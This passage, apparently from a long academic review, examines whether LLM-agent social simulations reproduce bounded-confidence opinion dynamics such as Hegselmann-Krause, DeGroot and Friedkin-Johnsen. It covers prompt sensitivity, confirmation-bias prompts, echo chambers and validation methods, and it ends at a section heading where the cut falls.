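One measure is how often an agent's new opinion falls on the wrong side, favouring free markets where the reference model favours planning, or the reverse. With the base prompts this happened in 9 to 16% of cases. After a small change of wording the rate rose to between 18 and 44%, and when the prompt asked for the score directly it reached 48 to 58%, where random guessing would give about 50%.

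Some of these errors may be small. If the reference model puts an agent at 0.05 and its post scores −0.05, the post is on the wrong side but off by only 0.1, or 5% of the scale. The increase is still hard to dismiss, because the reference model stayed the same while the wording changed. Ju and colleagues could tell which wording was worse only because they had correct answers to compare with. Without those answers, a researcher might have reported the results of whichever wording they tried first.

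Agents in other simulations also give their opinions as scores. In *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (2026), the prompt contains an agent's opinion as a percentage, a post and a request for a new opinion from 0 to 100. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, so the Llama error rates don't apply to them. But according to the appendix, small changes to a prompt may influence results.

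Newer models are still sensitive to such choices. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same strategic persona in several formats and had them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, cooperation fell from 98.2% with the plain format to 23.0% with the descriptive one. The largest difference between formats was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7 for DeepSeek V3.2.

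Much of the GPT-5.2 difference came from interaction. The same change of format shifted cooperation by 75 points when two agents responded to each other, but only by an average of 27 against opponents with fixed strategies. With DeepSeek, interaction made the effect smaller. Errors measured one update at a time may therefore grow or shrink in a free discussion, and the direction may depend on the model.

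Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed stances, which is closer to a political discussion than a game is. They measured how strongly agents tended to interact with others of the same stance, using a kind of correlation that is 0 when there is no such tendency and 1 when agents interact only with those who share their stance. Writing the personas as prose instead of bullet points changed this measure by 0.194 with GPT-5.2 and by 0.002 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Because stances were fixed, the result concerns whom agents choose to answer, not how they respond to what they read.

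*Bias Cascade* (2026) tested whether simulations with GLM-5.3 reproduce known effects from human studies. Success varied considerably between paraphrases of the same role instruction and also depended on the choice of model, but not on the number of agents or the amount of background information. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reran five experiments with societies of agents under stricter design rules, and the original collective effects often vanished or reversed.

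### What the program removes before the agent reads

In Ju and colleagues' published algorithm, code applies the confidence threshold by removing every post whose opinion differs from the agent's by more than ε before the agent reads anything. The agent then receives a prompt with instructions to give all the remaining posts equal weight. The prompt doesn't include the agent's own opinion, so the agent has little basis for judging which posts are far from it.

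Suppose an agent is at −0.3, its three neighbours are at −0.7, 0.1 and 1.0, and ε is 0.9. The program removes the post at 1.0, which is 1.3 away. The other two average −0.3, so Hegselmann-Krause predicts that the agent stays where it is. An agent that simply averages whatever it reads will match this prediction exactly. If the program had left the third post in, the same agent would have moved to 0.13, on the other side of neutral. The program applies the threshold by choosing which posts the agent reads, so the agent never has a chance to reject a distant opinion.

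An agent that was itself cautious about distant opinions could even score worse. Hegselmann-Krause gives equal weight to all opinions within ε. If an agent gave less weight to the more distant posts it received, as Moussaïd and colleagues' participants tended to do with very distant estimates, its opinion would usually differ from the reference model's, and the difference would count as an error.

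Probine and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that Hegselmann-Krause describes single steps of networked LLMs well. The design supports a weaker claim, that with suitable wording the agents roughly average the posts they receive, as the prompt tells them to. DeGroot's rule with equal weights, applied to the same filtered posts, would make the same predictions. To find out whether agents have a threshold, researchers would have to leave the distant posts in, drop the instruction about equal weights and tell each agent its own opinion, as in experiments that expose agents to opinions at every distance.

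### The reference model at ε = 0.9

The wrong-side rates come from runs with ε = 0.9, or 0.45 of the scale. Consensus takes about 0.2 of the scale in a dense network and 0.5 in a large sparse one, so 0.45 is well above the first threshold and slightly below the second. Fortunato estimated both thresholds in *On the Consensus Threshold for the Opinion Dynamics of Krause-Hegselmann*, counting a run as a failure if even one dissenter remained.

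In a dense network the consensus also arrives quickly. In a large population that starts evenly spread from −1 to 1, the person at −1 hears everyone up to −0.1 and moves to their average, −0.55, while the person at 1 moves to 0.55. After the second round the two outermost people are at about −0.11 and 0.11, and after the third everyone is at 0. The share of pairs too far apart to influence each other falls from 30% at the start to 4% after one round and zero after two. From then on Hegselmann-Krause is identical to plain averaging, so a good match in later rounds cannot show whether the agents apply a threshold.

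A reference model is also easy to match when its opinions all soon move close to neutral. Ju and colleagues included a baseline that always answers neutral, and at ε = 0.9 it matched the reference model about as well as the agents did.

They also tried smaller thresholds. The table gives the share of pairs whose opinions start further apart than the threshold, if opinions are evenly spread, and the usual outcome when everyone hears everyone.

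| ε on the −1 to 1 scale | Share of the scale | Pairs too far apart at the start | Usual outcome of Hegselmann-Krause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 72% | Two camps |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 56% | Consensus, but close to the transition |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 30% | Consensus within a few rounds |

At a threshold of 0.3, the reference opinions stay in two separate camps, and an agent that always answered neutral would be far from both. Smaller thresholds therefore better test whether agents can express and combine opinions correctly, but they are no better for testing bounded confidence, because the program removes more of the distant opinions before the agents see them.

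### Free discussions among newer agents

Llama-2 dates from 2023 and Llama-3 from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on later models. Those may well average posts more reliably, but lower error rates would still not show that a model has a threshold of its own, because the filter in the code would work the same way with any model.

The most similar newer study uses DeGroot's rule as its reference model but does not force the agents to follow it. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, placed 20 agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash in networks, most of them random, for 80 rounds. They prompted self-confident agents to give their own previous opinion a weight of 80% and open-minded agents to give theirs 60%. Both types were to divide the rest equally among their neighbours. From these weights and the starting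 opinions, DeGroot's rule yields an exact prediction of the final consensus.

The agents approached consensus, but usually not the one the DeGroot model predicted. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of their final opinions averaged 0.083, while the prediction's typical error was 0.32. When Yazici and colleagues sorted final opinions into for, neutral and against, the prediction was right 32% of the time, about as often as a random guess. The final opinion depended mainly on the topic. In discussions of Bitcoin, populations that started mostly in favour could end up against.

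The agents' speed of convergence fitted DeGroot's model much better than their final opinion did. In the model, disagreement halves every ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|) rounds, where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of weights and is closer to 1 when opinions spread slowly. At λ₂ = 0.9, that is 6.6 rounds. The agents' halving times followed this formula closely. A researcher who compared only the speed would have missed that the final opinion hardly matched the model's.

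Part of the agreement among the agents also came from the prompts. When Yazici and colleagues removed the numerical weights, the final standard deviation doubled to 0.165.

The good fit to DeGroot in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* doesn't contradict this, because the researchers estimated the weights from the discussions they were describing. Yazici and colleagues fixed the weights in advance, so their prediction could fail.

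### Belief rules outside the language model

In some 2026 designs, the program stores each agent's opinion as a number and updates it with a formula. The language model only puts the opinion into words and reads what other agents have written.

In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, the stored opinion b is a probability between 0 and 1. When an agent hears a comment, a language model rates from 0 to 1 how strongly it supports one side. With e for this rating and b₀ for the agent's starting opinion, the new opinion is

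b′ = b + η(e − b) + ρ(b₀ − b).

The first term after b moves the agent towards the comment, and the second pulls it back towards its starting opinion, as in Friedkin and Johnsen's model. A stubbornness parameter κ controls both weights. On the first update η is 1/(κ + 1), so an agent at 0.2 that hears a comment rated 0.9 moves to 0.34 if κ is 4 and to 0.24 if κ is 16. The agent moves towards a comment in proportion to the gap between them, however large the gap is, so the rule has no confidence threshold.

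The researchers set κ to seven values between 0.5 and 32 and then tried to recover it from the agents' behaviour. They compared each listener's movement with the speaker's stored opinion instead of the rating, because using the rating would have given back κ by arithmetic alone. The estimates were in the right order for all four models tested (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Llama 4 Scout and Claude Sonnet 4.6), but somewhat too low at the upper end, where a κ of 32 was estimated as 25 to 30. Putting the opinions into language evidently preserved them well enough for the researchers to recover κ approximately.

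The same design reveals translation errors, which Ju and colleagues' experiment combines with updating errors in a single figure. Populations with almost no stubbornness and an average starting opinion of 0.50 should have agreed near 0.50. GPT-5.4 agents did, but with the same formula, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents agreed at 0.15 and Llama 4 Scout agents at 0.01. With Claude, listeners received a mild opinion of 0.35 as 0.24, and such small shifts accumulated over the rounds. The topic was transport policy in an invented town, chosen so that the models would have no strong stance on it.

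*Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) updates an agent's opinion argument by argument. Each argument has a strength s between 0 and 1 and adds ln(1 + s·u) to a running total L if it supports the proposition, or subtracts the same amount if it opposes it. The parameter u sets how readily the agent takes up new evidence. For the arguments an agent starts with, an anchoring parameter a replaces u. The agent's stance is 2/(1 + e⁻ᴸ) − 1, which always lies between −1 and 1. If both parameters are 0.5, an agent with two supporting arguments of strength 0.8 has a stance of 0.32, and one new opposing argument of the same strength lowers it to 0.17. That reduction doesn't depend on how far the speaker's stance is from the agent's, so this rule has no threshold either.

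Such parameters give researchers control that prompts don't. In debates against a fixed series of counterarguments, raising u from 0.2 to 1.0 changed the final stance of GPT-4o mini agents from +0.81 to −0.49. Researchers can also fit the parameters to human data. Yang and colleagues fed the formula the arguments that people had received in 2,495 records of online discussions and compared the final stances it produced with those people's actual final stances. Its typical error was 0.466 on the scale from −1 to 1, only slightly lower than the 0.489 they would get by assuming that nobody changes their mind.

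Coding the update rule gives researchers control over how agents change their stances, but the results then provide less evidence about the language model. Yang and colleagues write that the changes in stance "largely reflect that rule by design", and they treat the LLM's own updating as a separate question. In their experiments, pairs of agents started 1.5 apart, at −0.75 and +0.75, and debated for 15 rounds. They ended an average of 0.53 apart with the formula, compared with 1.12 when a prompt asked the agents to reconsider their stance themselves.

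A design can also cite bounded-confidence models without including a confidence threshold. *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* traces its update equations to Hegselmann-Krause and Deffuant. But its published formula calculates the pull of an agent's peers by multiplying the agent's conformity, its trust in them, and the gap between their average attitude and its own. With a conformity of 0.6 and a trust of 0.7, the pull is 0.08 at a gap of 0.2 and 0.63 at a gap of 1.5, where a bounded-confidence rule with ε = 0.9 would give zero. Another hybrid, FDE-LLM, combines role-playing agents with differential equations trained on data from the Chinese platform Weibo, according to *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics*.

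Researchers could easily add a real cutoff to any of these formulas and then try to recover ε from the agents' movements, as they already do with κ. Success would show that the agents' posts convey opinions accurately enough for the cutoff to work, but the researchers would still have set the cutoff themselves.

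## Agent populations that split into camps, with and without instructions to do so

When researchers write a confidence threshold into the code, they can learn little about the language model from the resulting camps. Other researchers let the model update the agents' opinions and observe how the population changes. Only some of them add a sentence to the prompt that makes agents resist contrary views. Later papers often cite three of these experiments together as evidence that LLM agents can reproduce the polarisation and echo chambers of human societies.

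### Agreement by default

In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) ran groups of ten agents on GPT-3.5. Each agent had a persona that included details such as age, occupation and political leaning, and a starting opinion from −2 to 2, with two agents at each whole number. In each of 100 steps, the program picked two agents at random. One wrote a tweet, and the other read it and described its own opinion, which a separate language model converted into a number. Each agent read about ten tweets per run. All 15 topics, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy or whether the sky is blue on a sunny day, had a known answer. The researchers ran each topic once with a true claim and once with a false one.

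They measured the average final opinion and the standard deviation of opinions, which they call diversity. Diversity started at 1.49. Without further instructions, it fell to 0.60 for false claims and 0.66 for true ones, and the groups moved towards the accurate view, with average final opinions of −1.33 on false claims and +0.52 on true ones.

The agents tended to move towards the accurate view even when they reported their opinions repeatedly without reading any tweets. In another test, all ten agents started at +2, strongly supporting the claim that global warming is a hoax, and ended at an average of −1.3. Under bounded confidence, or any other rule that only averages opinions, a group that starts in complete agreement cannot move. This shift is model bias, and other researchers have since estimated its size.

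Chuang and colleagues then added one of two sentences to the prompt to induce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. The weak version told agents that they would be "more likely to believe" supporting information and less inclined to accept conflicting information. The strong version told them to believe only supporting information and "completely dismiss" conflicting information. The table gives the final diversity for two kinds of memory, one that keeps every earlier experience and one that keeps a running summary.

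| Instruction | False claims, full memory | True claims, full memory | False claims, summary | True claims, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Weak bias | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.23 |
| Strong bias | 1.24 | 1.52 | 1.33 | 1.65 |

Chuang and colleagues conclude that their agents replicate the general finding from classical models that stronger confirmation bias leads to more fragmentation. The pattern was similar with GPT-4, with the open model Vicuna and with 20 agents. But a group in which nobody changed their mind would also score 1.49, and two equal camps at opposite ends of the scale would score 2.11. The strong instruction therefore mostly stopped the agents from converging. They ended slightly more spread out than they began only on true claims.

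Diversity also doesn't indicate how many camps there are. Two camps, with five agents at −2 and five at +1, would score 1.58, hardly more than the starting population with its five different opinions. Comparing the number of camps in these runs with the number of groups in a bounded-confidence model would require each agent's final opinion.

The instruction also differs from a confidence threshold because it asks agents to judge whether a message contradicts their beliefs, whereas ε depends only on distance. Suppose an agent at +2 reads a neutral tweet and an agent at +1 reads a tweet at −1. Both gaps are 2 points, or 0.5 of the scale, so bounded confidence treats them alike. Under the instruction, the second agent has a clear reason to dismiss the tweet, but the first may not. The weak version is closer to the biased processing that Banisch and Shamon found in people.

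The weak instruction doesn't always preserve disagreement. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, 13 of 25 agents had almost the same instruction in their prompts. The agents ran on one of three small open models and spent ten rounds discussing a topic with no correct answer, which was abortion, climate policy, immigration or the general political direction of a country. The researchers also ran each group's agents alone, each rereading only its own previous text. The variance of opinions fell by an average of 44% in the solo runs and by 70 to 86% in the groups, depending on the network. In 98 of 108 runs, the group's opinions ended less varied than those of the same agents alone.

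The groups rarely settled on moderate opinions, even though starting stances were balanced around neutral and plain averaging would have produced them. In 53 runs, every agent that still held a stance ended on the same side, and in 21 of these the whole population ended at one extreme. Only two runs ended with at least seven firmly committed agents on each side. The bias sentence didn't prevent convergence, but it may have slowed it, since the researchers didn't run the groups without it for comparison.

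### The circularity charge and a reply

If researchers tell agents to dismiss contrary information and the agents then fail to agree, the result may show only that the agents followed instructions. Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026), in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, warn that researchers can inadvertently tune prompts until the prompts guarantee a desired social outcome. A match with a classical model is then unsurprising, because the model and the prompt contain much the same assumption.

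A defender could reply that Hegselmann and Krause also chose the confidence bound ε themselves. Their simulations are informative because it isn't obvious from a rule how it will affect a whole population. A prompt can likewise be an experimental treatment if the researcher compares agents that receive it with agents that don't, as Chuang and colleagues did. The prompt doesn't guarantee the outcome either, since most groups in *Redundancy Is Not Independence* converged even though half of their members had the weak instruction.

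This reply supports a conclusion about how the sentence affects agents. A conclusion about people also requires the treatment to be realistic in strength. Chuang and colleagues took their two strengths from a spectrum in a 2021 modelling study by Lorenz, Neumann and Schröder, and did not match the agents' responses to measured human ones. "More likely" could mean a difference of 5% or 50%, and different language models may interpret it differently.

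To calibrate the prompt, a researcher could show people and agents the same messages from the other side and compare how far their opinions move. Suppose people move an average of 20% of the gap, agents without the sentence in their prompt move 40%, and agents with it move 5%. If a share f of the agents have the sentence, the average is 0.40(1 − f) + 0.05f, which equals 20% when f is about 0.57. The researcher would then give the sentence to 57% of the agents and predict the outcome of group discussions not used in the calibration.

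The calibration should match the variation between individuals as well as the average response. Some agents in this population hardly respond to opponents and others respond strongly, while the people might all move about 20%. The responsive agents could link the two sides, much as a few open-minded members do in Deffuant's model, and so merge camps that would have stayed apart among the people. Banisch and Shamon's estimates of biased processing could serve as one human target, because they come from people's responses to real arguments.

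### Camps without an instruction to disagree

Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, gave their agents no explicit instruction to be biased. Thousands of agents, run mainly on ChatGPT, discussed party allegiance, gun control or an abortion ban. The agents had no personas beyond an opinion on a five-level scale from left to right, and about 40% started neutral. In each round, an agent gave reasons for its opinion, chose whether to talk to an existing contact or a random new agent, and wrote a message to persuade the other. Agents then read the messages from their contacts and updated their opinions.

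During the discussion, the neutral group shrank from 40% to 22.5% on party allegiance, 5.1% on abortion and 0.4% on gun control. The agents that left it formed a left-leaning and a right-leaning camp. This movement away from the middle is stronger evidence of polarisation than a standard deviation close to its starting value.

Bounded confidence does not easily explain that change. Neighbouring answers on a five-level scale are a quarter of the scale apart. With a confidence threshold smaller than that, agents would ignore everyone with a different answer and stay where they were. With a larger one, the many neutral agents would pull moderates on both sides towards them, so the centre would normally grow. Bounded-confidence models can produce a similar end state, but these agents reached it from a start that should have favoured agreement.

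The left-leaning camp was larger at first, unlike the more balanced camps that the researchers report for real populations. To find out why, they paired agents with the same opinion. Right-leaning agents occasionally switched to the left after a single exchange, but left-leaning agents didn't switch to the right. Some agents also contradicted themselves. For example, a neutral agent declared strong support for the Democratic party. These contradictions were more common among right-leaning agents.

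Piao and colleagues then prompted agents to check whether their reasons, messages and opinions were consistent with their current position, and to rewrite any that were not. The two camps became balanced. The researchers conclude that polarisation came from the interaction between agents, not from the model's left-leaning bias.

The self-check weakens the explanation that a shared political bias created the camps, but it is also an instruction that favours keeping one's current opinion. The researchers measured inconsistency by how often agents changed their opinion after talking to someone who already agreed with them, so a perfectly consistent agent would never change its opinion in such a conversation. They also introduced the self-check after seeing the imbalance, so the balanced camps do not count as an independent, successful prediction of human data. The instructions to justify and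 persuade may also have mattered. An agent that has to defend a neutral position may find more to write in favour of one side, and that text could then shape its later opinion.

Agents may also have kept their opinions because their choice of contacts seldom exposed them to different ones. The proportion of interactions within the same camp rose to between 48.5% and 88.3%, depending on the topic, while only 7.4% to 10.2% were between opponents. But changing the ties in an already polarised network did little to reduce polarisation, and encouraging agents to be open to different opinions worked better. If separation alone had maintained the camps, new ties should have helped more, so the agents' responses to opponents probably mattered too. Piao and colleagues found that encounters with opponents did not reliably make agents more moderate and could make them more extreme, which would be repulsion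 instead of bounded confidence.

### A direct comparison with two reference models

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Echo Chambers*, directly compared LLM agents with reference models. They ran 50 agents on GPT-4o mini for 30 simulated days. Each agent had a persona, a memory of the current day, a summary of earlier days and a belief from −2 to 2. The conversations shown in the paper are about euthanasia. The agents were connected in one of three kinds of network. Small-world networks have close-knit neighbourhoods with a few long-distance links, scale-free networks have a few members with many contacts, and random graphs link people by chance.

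The researchers ran a bounded-confidence model and a Friedkin-Johnsen model alongside the agents. They measured polarisation (the variance of beliefs across the population), disagreement (based on squared differences between neighbours) and correlation (the similarity between an agent's belief and those of its neighbours). A stronger echo chamber should raise polarisation and correlation and lower disagreement. The table gives the changes from the start to the end of the runs.

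| Network | Measure | Friedkin-Johnsen | Bounded confidence | LLM agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world | Polarisation | −0.240 | −0.219 | +0.584 |
| Small-world | Disagreement | −0.285 | −0.254 | −0.185 |
| Small-world | Correlation | +0.576 | +0.418 | +0.400 |
| Scale-free | Polarisation | −0.227 | +0.238 | +0.584 |
| Scale-free | Disagreement | −0.258 | +0.147 | −0.471 |
| Scale-free | Correlation | +0.447 | +0.194 | +0.670 |
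| Random | Polarisation | −0.221 | +0.002 | +0.936 |
| Random | Disagreement | −0.177 | −0.003 | +0.164 |
| Random | Correlation | +0.209 | +0.029 | +0.486 |

In Wang and colleagues' study, the bounded-confidence model changed in the same direction as the agents in only six of the nine comparisons, and in one of those six it changed by just 0.002. The Friedkin-Johnsen model, which has no threshold, matched the direction in five. These results give little reason to believe that the agents follow bounded confidence in particular, though Wang and colleagues describe them as mostly consistent with the numerical models.

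The bounded-confidence model started from the same kind of uniform opinion distribution as the agents, but the paper's main text doesn't give values for ε, μ (the rate of movement) or the stubbornness in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, or explain how the researchers chose them. Readers therefore can't tell whether the comparison with the reference models was fair. A different ε could have changed both the size and the direction of the differences.

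The agents themselves had a known threshold, but it limited which opinions they saw. The program showed each agent only the opinions of neighbours within 2 points of its own, which is half the length of the scale. With a threshold that wide (ε = 0.5), bounded-confidence populations typically reach consensus, and their variance falls to about zero. The reference model's variance fell by only 0.219 in the small-world network and rose in the scale-free one. Its ε may therefore have been much smaller than 2 points, or its opinions may have moved too slowly to settle within 30 days.

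Wang and colleagues count agreement with the numerical models as validation of their simulation, but they attribute disagreement, which arose mainly because the agents polarised more, to the numerical models' limitations, so either result supports the agents. For the comparison to test the simulation, they would have had to state beforehand which differences would count against it, or use human data to decide whether the agents or the numerical models were more realistic.

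They also checked the agents against personality research, which finds that agreeable and neurotic people are easier to influence. Agents with such personas changed their beliefs by an average of 1.09 points, compared with 0.83 for the others. With 50 agents and a standard deviation of about 0.9 in each group, the standard error of this difference is at least 0.25, so the difference of 0.26 could easily be due to chance. Even a clear difference would partly reflect instructions, because the prompts included the personality descriptions.

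Sarangi and colleagues rebuilt the simulation and ran it five times per condition. In the scale-free network, polarisation rose by 0.590, almost the same as in the original. In the random graph it rose by 0.460 instead of 0.936, and in the small-world network disagreement no longer fell. They therefore reproduced the general tendency to polarise, but not all of the differences between networks.

They then changed which opinions agents saw in the scale-free network. Final polarisation was 2.72 when agents read similar opinions, 2.43 when they read randomly chosen neighbours and 1.80 when they mostly read opponents. Subtracting the reported increase of 0.59 from 2.72 gives a starting value of about 2.13, so reading mostly opponents reduced polarisation below its starting level. If agents ignored distant opinions, polarisation should have stayed close to that level. A pull towards one default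 stance could also have reduced it, but the same pull should have affected agents that read similar opinions, and polarisation rose among them.

Some increase in polarisation remained with random exposure, so the filter was not the only cause. Wang and colleagues likewise report that echo chambers still formed when they removed the filter. Exchanging reasons may have contributed, as argument communication theory would predict. In one example, an agent went from a balanced view of euthanasia to strongly rejecting it within eight days, after remembering a contact's argument about the inherent value of life.

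The result also depended on the agents' memory and on the language model. When Sarangi and colleagues placed the agents on a Twitter-like platform, the correlation between neighbours ended at 0.41. It fell to 0.12 with a simpler memory that also left out the agents' own past decisions. With the original memory and the small model Qwen3.5-4B, the correlation was −0.11, and opinions were dispersed but did not form an echo chamber.

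### How researchers judge a successful simulation

Plausible conversations can make such simulations seem better validated than they are. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, review how researchers evaluate simulations with LLM agents. They call validation "the central challenge" in the title of the 2026 journal version. According to Bin Tareaf's (2026) summary in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, they criticise researchers for often judging simulations by how believable the transcripts are instead of by behavioural criteria.

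The agent in the euthanasia example may have given a convincing reason for a change of opinion that it would have made anyway. To find out whether the remembered argument caused the change, a researcher would have to rerun the same day without that argument. Comparing agents with a mathematical model avoids relying on plausible explanations, but a match doesn't show that the agents behave like people unless someone has shown that people follow the model.

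The choice of measure also matters, because variance alone does not distinguish a population in which opponents talk from one divided into echo chambers. If ten people sit in a circle, five with opinion 0 and five with opinion 1, the variance is 0.25 wherever they sit. Every pair of neighbours disagrees if the opinions alternate, but only two of the ten pairs disagree if the five zeros sit together.

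Bin Tareaf found that the dispersion of opinions and the segregation of agents can change in opposite directions. He ran 991 simulations of 100 agents each, with six political topics and six language models, and varied the mix of personalities. Groups with more varied personalities held more dispersed opinions but were less segregated, so whether they counted as more polarised depended on the measure. Groups with similar personalities tended to become echo chambers in which most agents agreed.

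Personality also complicates comparisons with bounded-confidence models, which describe how people respond to opinions and don't represent personality. Raising agents' openness increased polarisation when they were disagreeable and reduced it when they were agreeable. A researcher could fit a different ε to each population, but the fitted values would describe the effects of the personality mixtures without explaining them. If the mixture of personas differs from the human population it represents, a match in the final number of camps could be accidental.

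### Different routes to the same two camps

Suppose four people start with opinions of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. Under Hegselmann-Krause with ε = 0.25, the lower two meet at 0.2 and the upper two at 0.8. The same happens if they have no threshold but each talks only to the person whose opinion is closest. It also happens if nobody influences anybody, but two people have a default stance of 0.2 and the other two 0.8, which they return to whenever asked. Repulsion can create two camps as well, though it tends to push them towards the ends of the scale, a difference that would not show up in a survey that records only "for" and "against".

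Researchers can tell these explanations apart by showing someone in the lower camp an opinion of 0.8 and seeing how they respond, or by rerunning the experiment with the original four people but without any contact.

| Explanation for the camps | Someone at 0.2 sees an opinion of 0.8 | The four people never interact |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | Stays at 0.2 | Opinions stay where they started |
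| Repulsion | Moves below 0.2 | Opinions stay where they started |
| Selective ties | Moves above 0.2 | Opinions stay where they started |
| Different default stances | Stays at 0.2 | The same two camps form |

Real agents may combine several of these. Different default stances are a particular concern when personas include political loyalties, as in Chuang and colleagues' experiment, because a language model may associate each loyalty with a standard set of views. Using different language models in one population could also produce different defaults. If all the agents share one default, they should instead gather on one side, as many groups in *Redundancy Is Not Independence* did.

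Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-based Modeling*, show that selective ties can produce echo chambers without a confidence threshold. They mixed agents based on the language model Phi-4 with numerical agents that followed the Friedkin-Johnsen rule. The 50 agents' starting opinions came from Reddit comments on gun control and abortion. After every round, the program linked each agent to the five others whose opinions were closest to its original one. Echo chambers formed whatever the initial network and the proportion of each kind of agent, even when all the agents were of one kind.

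The LLM and numerical agents formed similar clusters but responded differently. On gun control, the final variance in opinion was 0.26 among LLM agents and 0.62 among numerical ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. The LLM agents had moved much further from their original positions, but the rule for choosing contacts still sorted them into clusters. Researchers who checked only for echo chambers would have concluded that the two kinds of agent behaved alike.

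*Cascades across networks are sufficient for the formation of echo chambers* (2021) shows that echo chambers can also form without long discussions, when opinions spread from person to person through a network just once. Bias, individual differences and repeated contact among the simulated people may strengthen the effect but aren't necessary.

The order in which ties and opinions change can provide further evidence. *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) added recommendation algorithms to a bounded-confidence model. When the algorithm recommended similar content, the network separated into communities before opinions diverged. This order did not occur when recommendations were based on existing links. A researcher who records ties and opinions in every round can therefore rule out some explanations that fit the end state equally well. But a matching sequence wouldn't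 prove that LLM agents have a confidence threshold, because the recommendation algorithm contributes to the sequence.

### Random changes can merge camps

The basic bounded-confidence models have no random changes of opinion, so once two camps are further than ε apart, they stay apart forever. People and LLM agents are less predictable. Vande Kerckhove and colleagues found that people's revised estimates vary in ways that no model of influence could predict. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same agent may express different opinions after reading the same posts.

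Even one random change can merge two camps. Suppose five people are at 0.2 and five at 0.6, and ε is 0.25. Under the Hegselmann-Krause rule, nobody moves. If one person from the lower camp then moves to 0.4 for unrelated reasons, that person is within ε of both camps, and the camps gradually merge.

| Round | Four people in the lower camp | Person in between | Five people in the upper camp |
|---|---|---|---|
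| After the random change | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Both camps start to include the person between them in their averages and move closer together. After round 3 they are less than 0.25 apart, so in the next round everyone averages over the whole group and reaches consensus. Without the random change, the same people with the same threshold would have stayed polarised.

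Noise can also create new groups. If noise moved someone in this consensus to 0.9, they would be 0.47 away from everyone else and would stay there until another random change brought them back within reach. With continuing noise, the number of groups may therefore change over time, so a single final count can be misleading.

The length of a run matters for the same reason. If each of the ten people has a 1% chance per round of making a change that links the camps, the first such change takes about 10 rounds on average. At 0.1%, it takes about 100. The agents in *Redundancy Is Not Independence* had ten rounds, and Wang and colleagues' agents had 30. Camps that remain at the end of such a run might be permanent, or an unusual post might link them in a longer run.

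Researchers must also distinguish random variation in agents' opinions from errors in measuring them. If a language model wrongly scores an agent's moderate post as extreme, the recorded variance may change, but the agent's neighbours still read the moderate post. If the agent writes an extreme post, its neighbours may respond to it. A researcher could ask the same agent to respond repeatedly to the same messages, and score each response several times to estimate the measurement error, in order to include the right amount of noise in a reference model. People and agents may differ in both kinds of variation, so two populations with the same ε could still end with different numbers of camps.

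## Whether agents respond less to distant opinions

Researchers can test LLM agents for a confidence threshold with the same kind of experiment they use on people. Agents are easier to test in one respect, because a researcher can show an agent the same message many times without it remembering earlier trials, and so find out whether it responds reliably or by chance.

### Single posts at every distance

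*Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi et al., 2026) reports such an experiment, run before the agents were used to study recommendation algorithms. Opinions lie on an eleven-step scale from −1 to 1, and each step has a label such as "slightly in favor". The recipient's prompt contains its current label, one of five descriptions of its stubbornness, a post about remote work and a note on whether the recipient is connected to the post's author. The recipient then chooses a label for its new opinion. The researchers tested every combination of author opinion, recipient opinion and stubbornness at least ten times, which gives at least 6,050 responses per model.

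Agents were most likely to change their opinion when the other opinion was 0.4 to 0.6 away from their own, or 20% to 30% of the scale. The probability declined at greater distances. The table gives the share of responses in which the agent changed its opinion.

| Model | Least stubborn agents, all distances | Most stubborn agents, all distances | All agents, distance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 64% | 33% | 17% |
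| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 51% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 72% | 37% | 8% |

An agent that followed the Hegselmann-Krause rule would move halfway towards any post within ε and ignore every post beyond it. The agents in this experiment often kept their opinion when the post was close, and sometimes changed it when the post came from the opposite end of the scale. When they changed, they moved by an average of 0.21 to 0.35 (one or two labels), depending on the model and their stubbornness.

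The rise at small distances is compatible with bounded confidence because the labels are 0.2 apart. Under Deffuant's rule with μ = 0.2, an agent that reads a post 0.2 away should move by 0.04, which is too little to change its label. At a distance of 0.6 it should move by 0.12, which rounds up to a move of one label.

As with people, the decline in the published averages at large distances could reflect either gradually fading influence or a mixture of thresholds. Researchers could use the individual responses to distinguish the two, because each model responded at least ten times to every combination of opinions and stubbornness.

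### Reading a value of ε off the curve

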